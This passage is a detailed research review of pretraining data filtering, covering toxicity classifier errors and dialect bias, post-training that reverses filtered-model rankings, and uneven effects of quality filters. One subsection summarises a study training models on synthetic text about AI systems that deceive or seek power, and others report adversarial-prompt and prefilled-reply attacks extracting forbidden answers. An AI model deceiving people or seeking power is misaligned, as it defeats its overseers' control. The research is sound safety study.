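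If the developer tests the classifier on more comments from the same collection, the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, and the classifier scores well by reproducing them. Its document-level F1 could be excellent while it removes harmless text that the crowdworkers misjudged. The experiment is only indirect evidence about pretraining filters, though further training on harmless comments is fairly close to filtering pretraining data.

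### False alarms in the filtered models' output

Perspective's scores became much less reliable for individual continuations after filtering. Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. As they applied stronger safeguards or combined several, people judged a smaller share of these continuations to be toxic. After strong filtering, most were false positives. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons.

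The prevalence of toxic continuations is part of the explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 continuations when a filter makes the model much less toxic.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 100 | 5 |
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 4 |
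| Harmless and flagged | 18 | 20 |
| Precision | 82% | 17% |

The model has improved a great deal, but 20 of the 24 flagged continuations are now harmless. If the developer keeps filtering to reduce the 24 further, most of the possible reduction would come from stopping the model from writing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. Welbl and colleagues raise this concern about their own strongest results, saying it is unclear whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity as people perceive it or only worsen the side effects.

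Words for minority groups are an example. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged continuations (those scoring above 0.5), compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model filtered at 0.05, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filter probably removed much of the swearing and open abuse that used to dominate the flagged text, leaving a larger share that Perspective flagged because of these words. The filtered model had fewer flagged continuations overall, so the increase doesn't mean that it wrote "gay" seven times as often.

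Only some of the 30.2% are mistakes. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. This suggests that about a third to two thirds of these flags were wrong, though the sample is small and reflects one person's judgment.

### Grading a model with the classifier that filtered its data

Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective for the training filter because it most closely matched the automatic test they would use later. This is a reasonable way to measure how far filtering can lower the toxicity score, but it makes the score a poor check on the filter. Suppose Perspective flags a harmless article about a gay couple as toxic. The filter removes the article, the model becomes less likely to write anything similar, and its toxicity score improves even though the mistake has made the model worse. Hartmann and colleagues, in their survey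 of research that relies on Perspective, say this combination of filter and test rewards errors instead of catching them.

The human ratings provide a partial test. The table shows how closely two classifiers agreed with people about which continuations were more toxic, measured by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. BERT here is a separate toxicity classifier that the researchers trained on public comments.

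| Model | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Standard, with BERT filtering the output | 0.35 | 0.62 |

When Perspective had filtered the training data, its agreement with human ratings fell a lot, while BERT's mostly held up. That fits the idea that a classifier rates toxicity less accurately in models it has helped to filter. The last row doesn't fit, because when BERT filtered the output, BERT's agreement rose slightly and Perspective's fell. The correlations come from about 300 continuations per model, so some of the differences may be noise. Either way, it is better to use human ratings than to assume that a classifier that worked on the original model still works on the filtered one.

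Automatic toxicity scores can mislead, as a test with tweets as prompts shows. By Perspective's scores, the most strictly filtered model was still more likely to produce toxic continuations of African-American English (probability 0.22) than of white-aligned English (0.14). Human raters saw no clear difference, giving average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. A developer who trusted Perspective might have responded to this apparent gap by filtering African-American English even more heavily.

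The same text can also call for different scores when a classifier judges a model's output and when it filters training data. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model generally shouldn't use slurs that a minority has reclaimed, because the model doesn't belong to that group. But a blog post in which a member of the group uses the word may be good training text. A classifier that gives both the same high score could be right to flag the model's output but wrong to remove the blog post from the training data.

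Another problem with using Perspective as a grader is that Jigsaw retrained it without publishing a record of versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The later version also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. A filtered model tested a year after its unfiltered counterpart could therefore seem less toxic even if the filter had no effect.

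### Do newer classifiers make fewer of these errors?

Newer classifiers have better overall scores on web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separate toxic text from text that only discusses a harmful topic, such as a medical article on suicide prevention. They wrote detailed instructions telling OpenAI's GPT-4o how to make this distinction, and compared its labels with those of two experts on 491 web pages.

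| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Most of the gain is in recall, so the new method mainly catches toxic pages that Perspective misses. It does less to reduce false alarms, and on a separate collection of short texts from OpenAI it had lower precision than Perspective (0.72 against 0.82). It also has trouble with pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. F1 for hate and violence was only 0.67, and a smaller classifier that the researchers trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 0.51. Mendu and colleagues don't break the errors down by dialect or by the groups a page mentions.

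Audits that compare groups find large differences. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality and found that 13 were more likely to remove web text in African-American English than text in the English associated with white Americans. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African-American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

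Commercial services have similar weaknesses. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five of them in 2024 and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech and tended to flag replies that argued against hate. On one collection of short posts, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 41.1% of the harmless ones and Perspective 42.3%. On another collection, Civil Comments, Perspective's rate was only 3.3%, compared with 17.1% for OpenAI's. Jigsaw developed Perspective and also released Civil Comments, so the low figure may partly reflect how well Perspective matches Jigsaw's own idea of toxicity.

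Larger models trained to check conversations seem to have this problem too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* tested three of them, from Meta, Alibaba and an academic group, on web sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. All three flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people (68.3% versus 43.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard). In a sample of 500 sentences, two linguistics students would have kept 91.3% of those the models flagged. This figure probably overstates how often the models are wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for the disagreement they caused.

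Some of the disagreement is about rules, not accuracy. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the hate speech policy for Google's ShieldGemma forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A reclaimed slur can fit both descriptions, and a classifier can't learn which rule its developer would apply from any amount of training data.

The threshold may matter as much as the choice of classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how often different filters removed sentences that named particular people. Perspective at a threshold of 0.8 removed 0.11% to 0.13% of mentions in each of four groups, divided by sex and by Western or postcolonial origin. A newer classifier built for the open corpus Dolma removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of that difference may be justified, since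 the Western women whom the filters removed most were pornographic actors. The even result for Perspective fits Welbl and colleagues' suggestion that Jigsaw's work to reduce bias concentrated on high scores, which would mean that a developer who filters at 0.05 gets little benefit from it.

All of these audits examine how classifiers label text, and none involved training a language model on the text the classifiers kept. Mendu and colleagues list that experiment as future work. Until someone runs it and reports results separately for each group and dialect, it's hard to know whether the higher F1 would produce a less biased model.

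## How post-training can reverse the ranking of filtered and unfiltered models

The comparisons of toxic output so far are mostly between base models, but most people use models that have also had post-training. This can change which of two models writes less toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard University trained base models on different amounts of toxic text. Training on more of it made the base models more toxic. But after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some toxic text were less toxic than the one trained on almost none.

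### A clean corpus with 4chan added

The Harvard researchers trained versions of OLMo 1B on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the mixtures contained between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

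Every model trained on the same amount of clean text, so missing clean text can't explain any damage. But the models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total, which could explain a gain. To check this, the researchers compared models at the same number of training tokens. Accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Random guessing gets 25%, so none of these models did well, and the 4chan text seems to have made little difference to general ability. But it improved toxicity detection, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results.

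### Why toxicity might become easier to remove

A language model seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while reading. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The Harvard researchers measure this overlap as entanglement. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions, each of length 1, the entanglement of concept i is

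E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

The overlap is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other direction, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Pushing the activations a distance α along vᵢ also moves them α(vᵢ · vⱼ) along vⱼ. So if toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, pushing a model's activations 10 units away from toxicity would also push them 8 units away from informal speech.

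The researchers suspected that rare concepts overlap more, and tested this in a tiny network with four-dimensional activations. They trained it on data from three Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The chains shared four symbols but used different probabilities, so the network had 12 combinations of chain and symbol to represent. Even if these were spread as evenly as possible, some pair would overlap by at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43.

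They then made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten networks on each mixture. The rare chain's features were more entangled than the rest. As the chain's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the level of the other features.

The researchers trained a probe for each of OLMo's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Each probe is a simple linear classifier that labels a text as toxic or harmless from the head's activations, and was trained on 8,960 human-labelled texts from Toxigen. The probes were on average 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

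This difference is small and supports the explanation only indirectly. A probe's accuracy measures how well a head separates toxic from harmless text, but the researchers didn't measure entanglement, the overlap with other concepts, in OLMo.

Both steps of the argument have some independent support. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to represent a factual relation linearly when the relevant terms often appear together in the training data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the more linearly accessible a concept is, the more steering can change the output, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Neither result is specific to toxicity.

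### Steering the models

The main post-training method in the Harvard study was inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations but leaves its weights alone. It has three steps:

1. Run labelled toxic and harmless texts through the model, record each head's activations, and train a probe on them.
2. Pick the heads whose probes are most accurate. The researchers used the top 30.
3. While the model writes, shift the activations of those heads away from the toxic direction.

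The researchers compared shifts of three sizes with a prompt asking for respectful output and with two common kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning on example responses and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is the Perspective score of the model's continuations, from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

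| Post-training | Toxigen, 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
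| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without post-training, the model with 4chan text is clearly worse. With any of the six methods it is better, on both sets of prompts.

At all three steering strengths, toxicity on Toxigen fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10% and increased beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. DPO's results were best at 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts, and worse at 20%. The researchers say that developers would need to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

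### What steering costs

If toxicity were less entangled in the model with 4chan text, steering should do less damage to that model's other abilities. Weak steering raised both models' loss by 0.03. Strong steering raised loss by 0.28 in the clean model (a 32% rise in perplexity) and by 0.61 in the model with 4chan text (an 84% rise). This may be because the same setting has a larger effect on a model with a clearer toxic direction, but the result still fits the entanglement explanation rather badly.

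It is fairer to compare settings with about the same loss, such as medium steering of the model pretrained with 4chan text (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probe experiment used Toxigen texts, so if the steering directions came from there too, RealToxicityPrompts is the better test of generalization. On that test, toxic pretraining text helps with light steering but not with heavier steering.

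DPO gives the most convincing result in the study. It reduced the filtered model's toxicity only a little, but it lowered the unfiltered model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 13.0, and the two models ended with almost the same loss. DPO also addresses the objection that inference-time intervention only works for people with access to a model's activations, because developers already use DPO and their customers don't need to do anything.

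### Reasons for caution

The models are small and were trained on about a ninth as much text as Longpre and colleagues' models. The toxic text is also extreme. Meta estimated that about 0.2% of documents in Llama 2's corpus were toxic, whereas the lowest nonzero share of 4chan here is 5%. Ordinary toxicity filters remove novels and harmless text in minority dialects as well as abuse, so adding 4chan posts to C4 isn't the same as restoring what those filters remove.

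Perspective scored all the output, with no human ratings as a check. This is especially worrying for strong steering, because a model that writes nonsense would also get a low toxicity score.

The researchers also attacked the models with adversarial prompts that an algorithm had optimized to get harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained with 4chan text. The test had 200 prompts, so the results differ by only 15 prompts, which could easily be chance.

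No one appears to have published a direct repeat of the experiment with larger models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with harmful pretraining data sometimes making the system safer and sometimes less safe.

### A similar reversal in a larger model

The closest larger test, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of bad behavior. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Three more trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, added either throughout training or only near the end.

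They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, before and after the same fine-tuning and DPO. The post-trained models also had an instruction saying that they were an AI assistant. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% |
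| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misbehaving AI, last 9% of training | 67% | 47% |
| Misbehaving AI, extra training at the end | 74% | 48% |

The filtered base model did much better than the one trained with extra bad examples throughout, but after post-training it did slightly worse. The ranking also reversed on 1,503 further questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents. On these, the filtered model scored 22% against the other model's 40% before post-training, and 26% against 19% afterward (lower is better). This decently supports the Harvard result, in a model nearly seven times as large and with a different kind of text.

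It isn't a clean replication, though. Choosing at random would give 50%, so some of these base models may have had little tendency either way. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and say they can't fully explain the results.

The reversal also depended on when the model saw the bad examples. Adding them late produced the worst models both before and after post-training, even though the late versions used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Post-training therefore does not always turn harmful text into an advantage. The best models in the study saw documents about AI systems behaving well, and they chose the bad action 12% of the time after post-training when those documents appeared throughout.

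### Which stage to test

The ranking of two filters on base models may therefore not hold for the models people use. The obvious remedy is to give every candidate the post-training it would get in the real product and compare the results. This adds fairly little compute to training twin models. Tice and colleagues, for example, used about 4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 550 billion for pretraining.

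Even a comparison made after safety training may come too early, because later fine-tuning can reveal differences between models. *Safety Pretraining* gave the same safety training to a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model and a version with extra safety data, after which both complied with almost no harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the standard model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8%. Rewriting moderately unsafe documents to explain their dangers, instead of deleting them, brought the rate down to 33.6%.

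*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, also found that the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of four, this time as a base model. The other three were trained on synthetic safety data as well, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of unsafe text by itself.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show that models with similar refusal rates can respond differently to further training. They trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. After identical fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often.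 DPO for general helpfulness then reduced the refusal rate of the copy trained on web pages by 32.2 percentage points and that of the other copy by 24.0.

As in Tice and colleagues' experiment, text near the end of pretraining had the most lasting effect. When Lu and colleagues put the safety text before a block of web text instead of after it, most of the protection disappeared. The effect also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of training, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 after 4 trillion, which is a reason for caution in applying small experiments to commercial models. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, which a developer would want to measure too.

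### Tendencies and knowledge

All of these reversals concern tendencies, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge works differently. Rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts, and post-training can teach a model to avoid it. But precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and changing a model's manner doesn't supply the facts in documents it was never trained on. They present this as speculation, though their results fit it, since their filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats.

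The link between how often a topic appears in the training data and how clearly the model represents it may even favor filtering for weapons knowledge. A developer would prefer that the model represent weapons facts badly or not at all, whereas a clear internal direction for toxicity helps the developer steer the model away from it.

However, a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from related ones. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the only forbidden knowledge was which drug would cause a given harm. They removed every statement of that kind but kept ordinary statements about side effects, which contain the same facts in reverse. The model learned to refuse direct requests for the forbidden answers, but gave them 30.6% of the time when the researchers wrote the first words of its reply. After harmless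 fine-tuning, the figure was 43.2%.

Removing the side effects as well brought both figures close to zero, so in this case stricter filtering did produce a safer model after post-training. It also cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. The model had only 135 million parameters and the world was very simple, but real weapons filters could have the same problem if ordinary biology papers contain enough information to reconstruct what the filter removed. Refusing a dangerous request is itself a tendency, so even a filter that removes knowledge could affect how well refusal training works.

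## Quality filters that help some domains and harm others

Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering helped on average, but its effects varied widely between subjects. This variation is unexpected because quality filters, unlike toxicity and hazard filters, are meant to remove text that teaches a model very little, such as advertisements, boilerplate and garbled pages. The classifier's ratings of different kinds of text were also a poor guide to which subjects would gain.

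### The classifier and its reference set

Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that Google had built for two earlier language models, GLaM and PaLM. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *GLaM* that they chose a linear classifier, a simple type, for its speed. They trained it to distinguish a reference set of Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from other web pages. It scores a document by the words it contains, ignoring their order.

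Du and colleagues sampled web pages at random instead of using a fixed threshold. Better-scoring pages had a higher chance of selection, but some low-scoring pages would still be kept in case the classifier was systematically wrong about them. To test the filter, they trained two smaller versions of GLaM, one with filtered web pages and one with unfiltered pages. The filtered version did better on average, both on tasks that involve writing an answer and on those that involve choosing one.

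Longpre and colleagues used hard thresholds instead. Their scores run from 0, for text most like the reference set, to 1, for text least like it, so a lower threshold is stricter. They tried four thresholds, removing C4 documents that scored above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed documents that scored below 0.5.

### Results by domain

The table shows the change in question-answering performance, in percent, relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4. Contrast sets are existing questions that researchers altered slightly to make them harder.

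| Filter | Data kept | Average | Books | Wikipedia | Web | Academic | Biomedical | Common sense | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, below 0.5 | 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 | −4.5 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 | −6.4 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +6.4 | +6.1 | +4.7 | +6.1 |
| Above 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
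| Above 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +6.8 |
| Above 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | −1.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +4.2 |

Filtering improved the average at every threshold. The mildest filter gave the best average, and the strictest, which discarded more than half of the corpus, still beat no filter by 0.7%. But from the mildest filter to the strictest, the loss on books tripled and a 1.2% gain on Wikipedia questions became a 1.2% loss. A developer who looked only at the average would miss these losses.

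Longpre and colleagues also ran the classifier on the sources in the Pile. Wikipedia scored highest, followed by books and then by web pages linked from Reddit. Biomedical papers, code and academic papers scored low. Yet filtering by these scores harmed performance on questions about books and improved it on biomedical ones.

The category names create part of this puzzle. The "academic" questions come mostly from school exams and textbooks. Three of the four biomedical datasets are also among the six academic ones, so the two largest gains at the mildest threshold are partly the same gain counted twice. The classifier might rate a clear web page about photosynthesis as much more similar to Wikipedia than a paper full of gene names. It could easily rate research papers low and still select text that helps with school science.

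The loss on books is harder to explain, because books were in the reference set.

### How much could be chance

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each filter, and the Books column comes entirely from one dataset, NarrativeQA, so some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The academic gain falls from 6.4% to −0.3% when the filter removes another 7% of the corpus, then rises to 1.0% when it removes more. That 7% is unlikely to have held nearly everything that helped with school science, so chance probably raised or lowered the score of at least one of these models. The change on Wikipedia from +1.2% to −1.2% is also too small to trust.

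*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large the noise can be. Training the classifier on a different random sample of text changed the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models by about 0.3% in Arabic and 0.8% in French. These accuracies are averaged over several tests, and results on a single test would usually vary more.

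The loss on books looks more reliable. All four filters made performance worse, the strictest by the most, and the inverse filter improved it by 2.1%. These comparisons share one unfiltered model, so an unusually good score for that model could have produced all four losses, but it would probably have made the inverse filter look worse too. It is believable that the filters hurt performance on books, although the exact size of the loss is unreliable.

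*Edu-QuRating* (September 2026), a study of filters that rate several educational qualities, found that the gains varied by task. It compared single runs, which are still common in this research.

### More toxic output from both filters

The four quality filters increased toxic generation by 7.3% to 11.1%, and the inverse filter, which removed high-quality text, increased it by 9.7%. The classifier's score can't explain both results, because if high-quality text made a model more toxic, removing it should have made the model less toxic. Documents rated high and low also had about the same toxicity, so neither kind of filter should have changed the share of toxic text much.

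The two filters might have removed different kinds of harmless text. An ordinary quality filter discards dull advertisements, while an inverse filter discards encyclopedia-like pages. Toxic generation rose when Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the Pile, which fits this idea, but they didn't test it directly.

The increase may also be smaller than it looks. On prompts about gender, race and religion, the unfiltered C4 model's rate of toxic continuations is 3.4% in the quality results and 3.9% in the toxicity results. With the baseline figures from the toxicity results, all five increases shrink to between about 3% and 6%. The 95% margins for these prompts also overlap. Quality filtering doesn't seem to have reduced toxic output, but it is less certain that it increased it.

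### What the filter removes and what it keeps

The inverse filter and the ordinary filter at 0.9 both kept 73% of C4, so comparing them largely avoids the problem of shrinking corpora. Discarding low-scoring rather than high-scoring text improved the average by 4.3 points and performance on Wikipedia questions by 4.7 points, but worsened performance on books by 5.6 points.

This suggests that different subjects depend on different parts of the corpus. Removing the worst text barely improved performance on Wikipedia questions, while removing the best text hurt it badly. On school science questions, removing the worst 9% improved performance a lot. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the amount of medium-quality text may also matter, which sorting pages only into good and bad would not account for.

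Removing bad text can also help for reasons that have little to do with the reference set. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) filtered web text with several reference sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results, always keeping enough text to train without repetition. As the filters became stricter, the models generally got better at ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

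But as filtering got stricter, the models got better and then worse at predicting every reference set except ARC-Easy. For two of those sets, strict filtering made a model's predictions worse than if it had trained on unfiltered web text. Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to scores that favor documents unlike the ordinary web as well as documents like the reference set. Their finding that a filter can make a model worse at predicting the text that defined good quality makes the poorer results on books less surprising. It doesn't directly explain them, because Longpre and colleagues tested answers to questions about books, not the prediction of book text.

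### Gains that turn to losses as filtering tightens

A strict filter can discard too much of the variety in a corpus. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this by filtering Common Crawl at six levels, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents, and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each level. The filter's classifier used web pages linked from Reddit as its reference set.

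Gao copied the random selection that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Here a higher score s means better text. For each document, the filter draws a random number from a Pareto distribution and keeps the document if the number is greater than 1 − s. If the distribution starts at zero, as it must for this rule to discard anything, then

probability of keeping a document = 1 / (2 − s)^α

Raising α makes the filter stricter. The filter keeps a document with the worst possible score half the time when α is 1, but only once in 256 times when α is 8. Even a document that scores 0.9 has only about a 47% chance of being kept when α is 8.

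Gao tested the models on 13 tasks. Some scores were close to chance or too noisy to show a trend. On most of the other tasks, performance improved and then got worse as filtering became stricter, with the turning point varying by task. The model trained on the most heavily filtered data was almost never the best. Gao explains this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. A mild filter mostly removes junk, but a strict one also removes decent pages and keeps those that share superficial features with the reference set.

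To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from the kind of web page in the reference set, then measured how much of the filtered text looked like books. The share stayed roughly level until the filter had discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Performance on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test similar to the book text, fell only after the filter had discarded about another 20%. Text resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear earlier than text resembling books.

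Gao's results are decent evidence that strict filters remove useful kinds of text, but some of the decline comes from how it was measured. The second classifier gives text a lower book score the more it resembles the reference set, and the filter selects text that resembles the reference set. The results also can't fully explain the loss on books in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, where the loss appeared after the filter had removed only 9% of the corpus.

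A strict filter doesn't necessarily hurt performance if the training mixture includes other sources. Du and colleagues kept about 143 billion of 7 trillion tokens of web text (2%) and still improved their average scores. But web pages made up only 42% of their mixture and books made up 20%, so the filter could discard nearly every book-like web page without leaving the model short of books. Longpre and colleagues filtered a corpus made entirely of web pages, so their models had no other source to replace what the filter removed.

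### One score for several properties

Words that are common in the reference set can reflect a document's subject, formality or length as well as its usefulness. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. Their version distinguished the reference set from ordinary web pages with an F1 of 90.4%, and they used it to score articles from American high school newspapers.

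In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, after adjustment for length and pronouns. Sports articles scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The scores didn't correlate with the factual reliability of news sources or with whether books had won literary awards. The classifier had a high F1 because it was good at recognizing a mixture of subjects and styles.

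Many developers now use educational classifiers, which predict how a large language model would rate a page's usefulness for teaching. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one of the best known. Its developers asked Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 and trained a small classifier on most of the ratings. With a threshold of 3, the classifier had an F1 of 82% on the remaining ratings. The developers used it to select 1.3 trillion tokens from a corpus of 15 trillion, and called the resulting dataset FineWeb-Edu.

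The developers used F1 to pick the best version of the classifier, but they chose the threshold by its effect on trained models. They settled on a threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and performance on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The filter favored pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on the filtered text were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting general web pages and Reddit posts.

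### Educational scores and Wikipedia style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (May 2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether educational classifiers respond to style when the information stays the same. They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. The model was told to keep every fact, add none, and stay within about 10% of the original length. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions of each document.

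| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly above threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The score for one customer's cheerful account of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 once the text had a heading and referred to its writer as "a user". The score for a lesson plan about binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed. In a second test, with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose in every area.

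Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the language model whose ratings the classifiers imitate. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the language model's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers chose documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages may be smaller.

Some of the increase in scores may be deserved. Pages lose points under the rating instructions for disorganized or incoherent writing, and a rewrite can fix both. A change in style could even make a page better training text, and other researchers have rewritten web pages in Wikipedia style for that purpose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment shows that a page can pass or fail because of its presentation, which is a worry if the rejected version contains facts that the model needs. They didn't train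 any language models, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the newly accepted pages would help or harm one.

### Choosing the mix of subjects separately

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of reversal with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and then largely fixed it. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. Every model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens, so the amount of training data can't explain the differences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

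| Test | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu filter | Filter with a chosen mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 62.2 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| Social common sense (Social IQa) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| Average of nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.2 |

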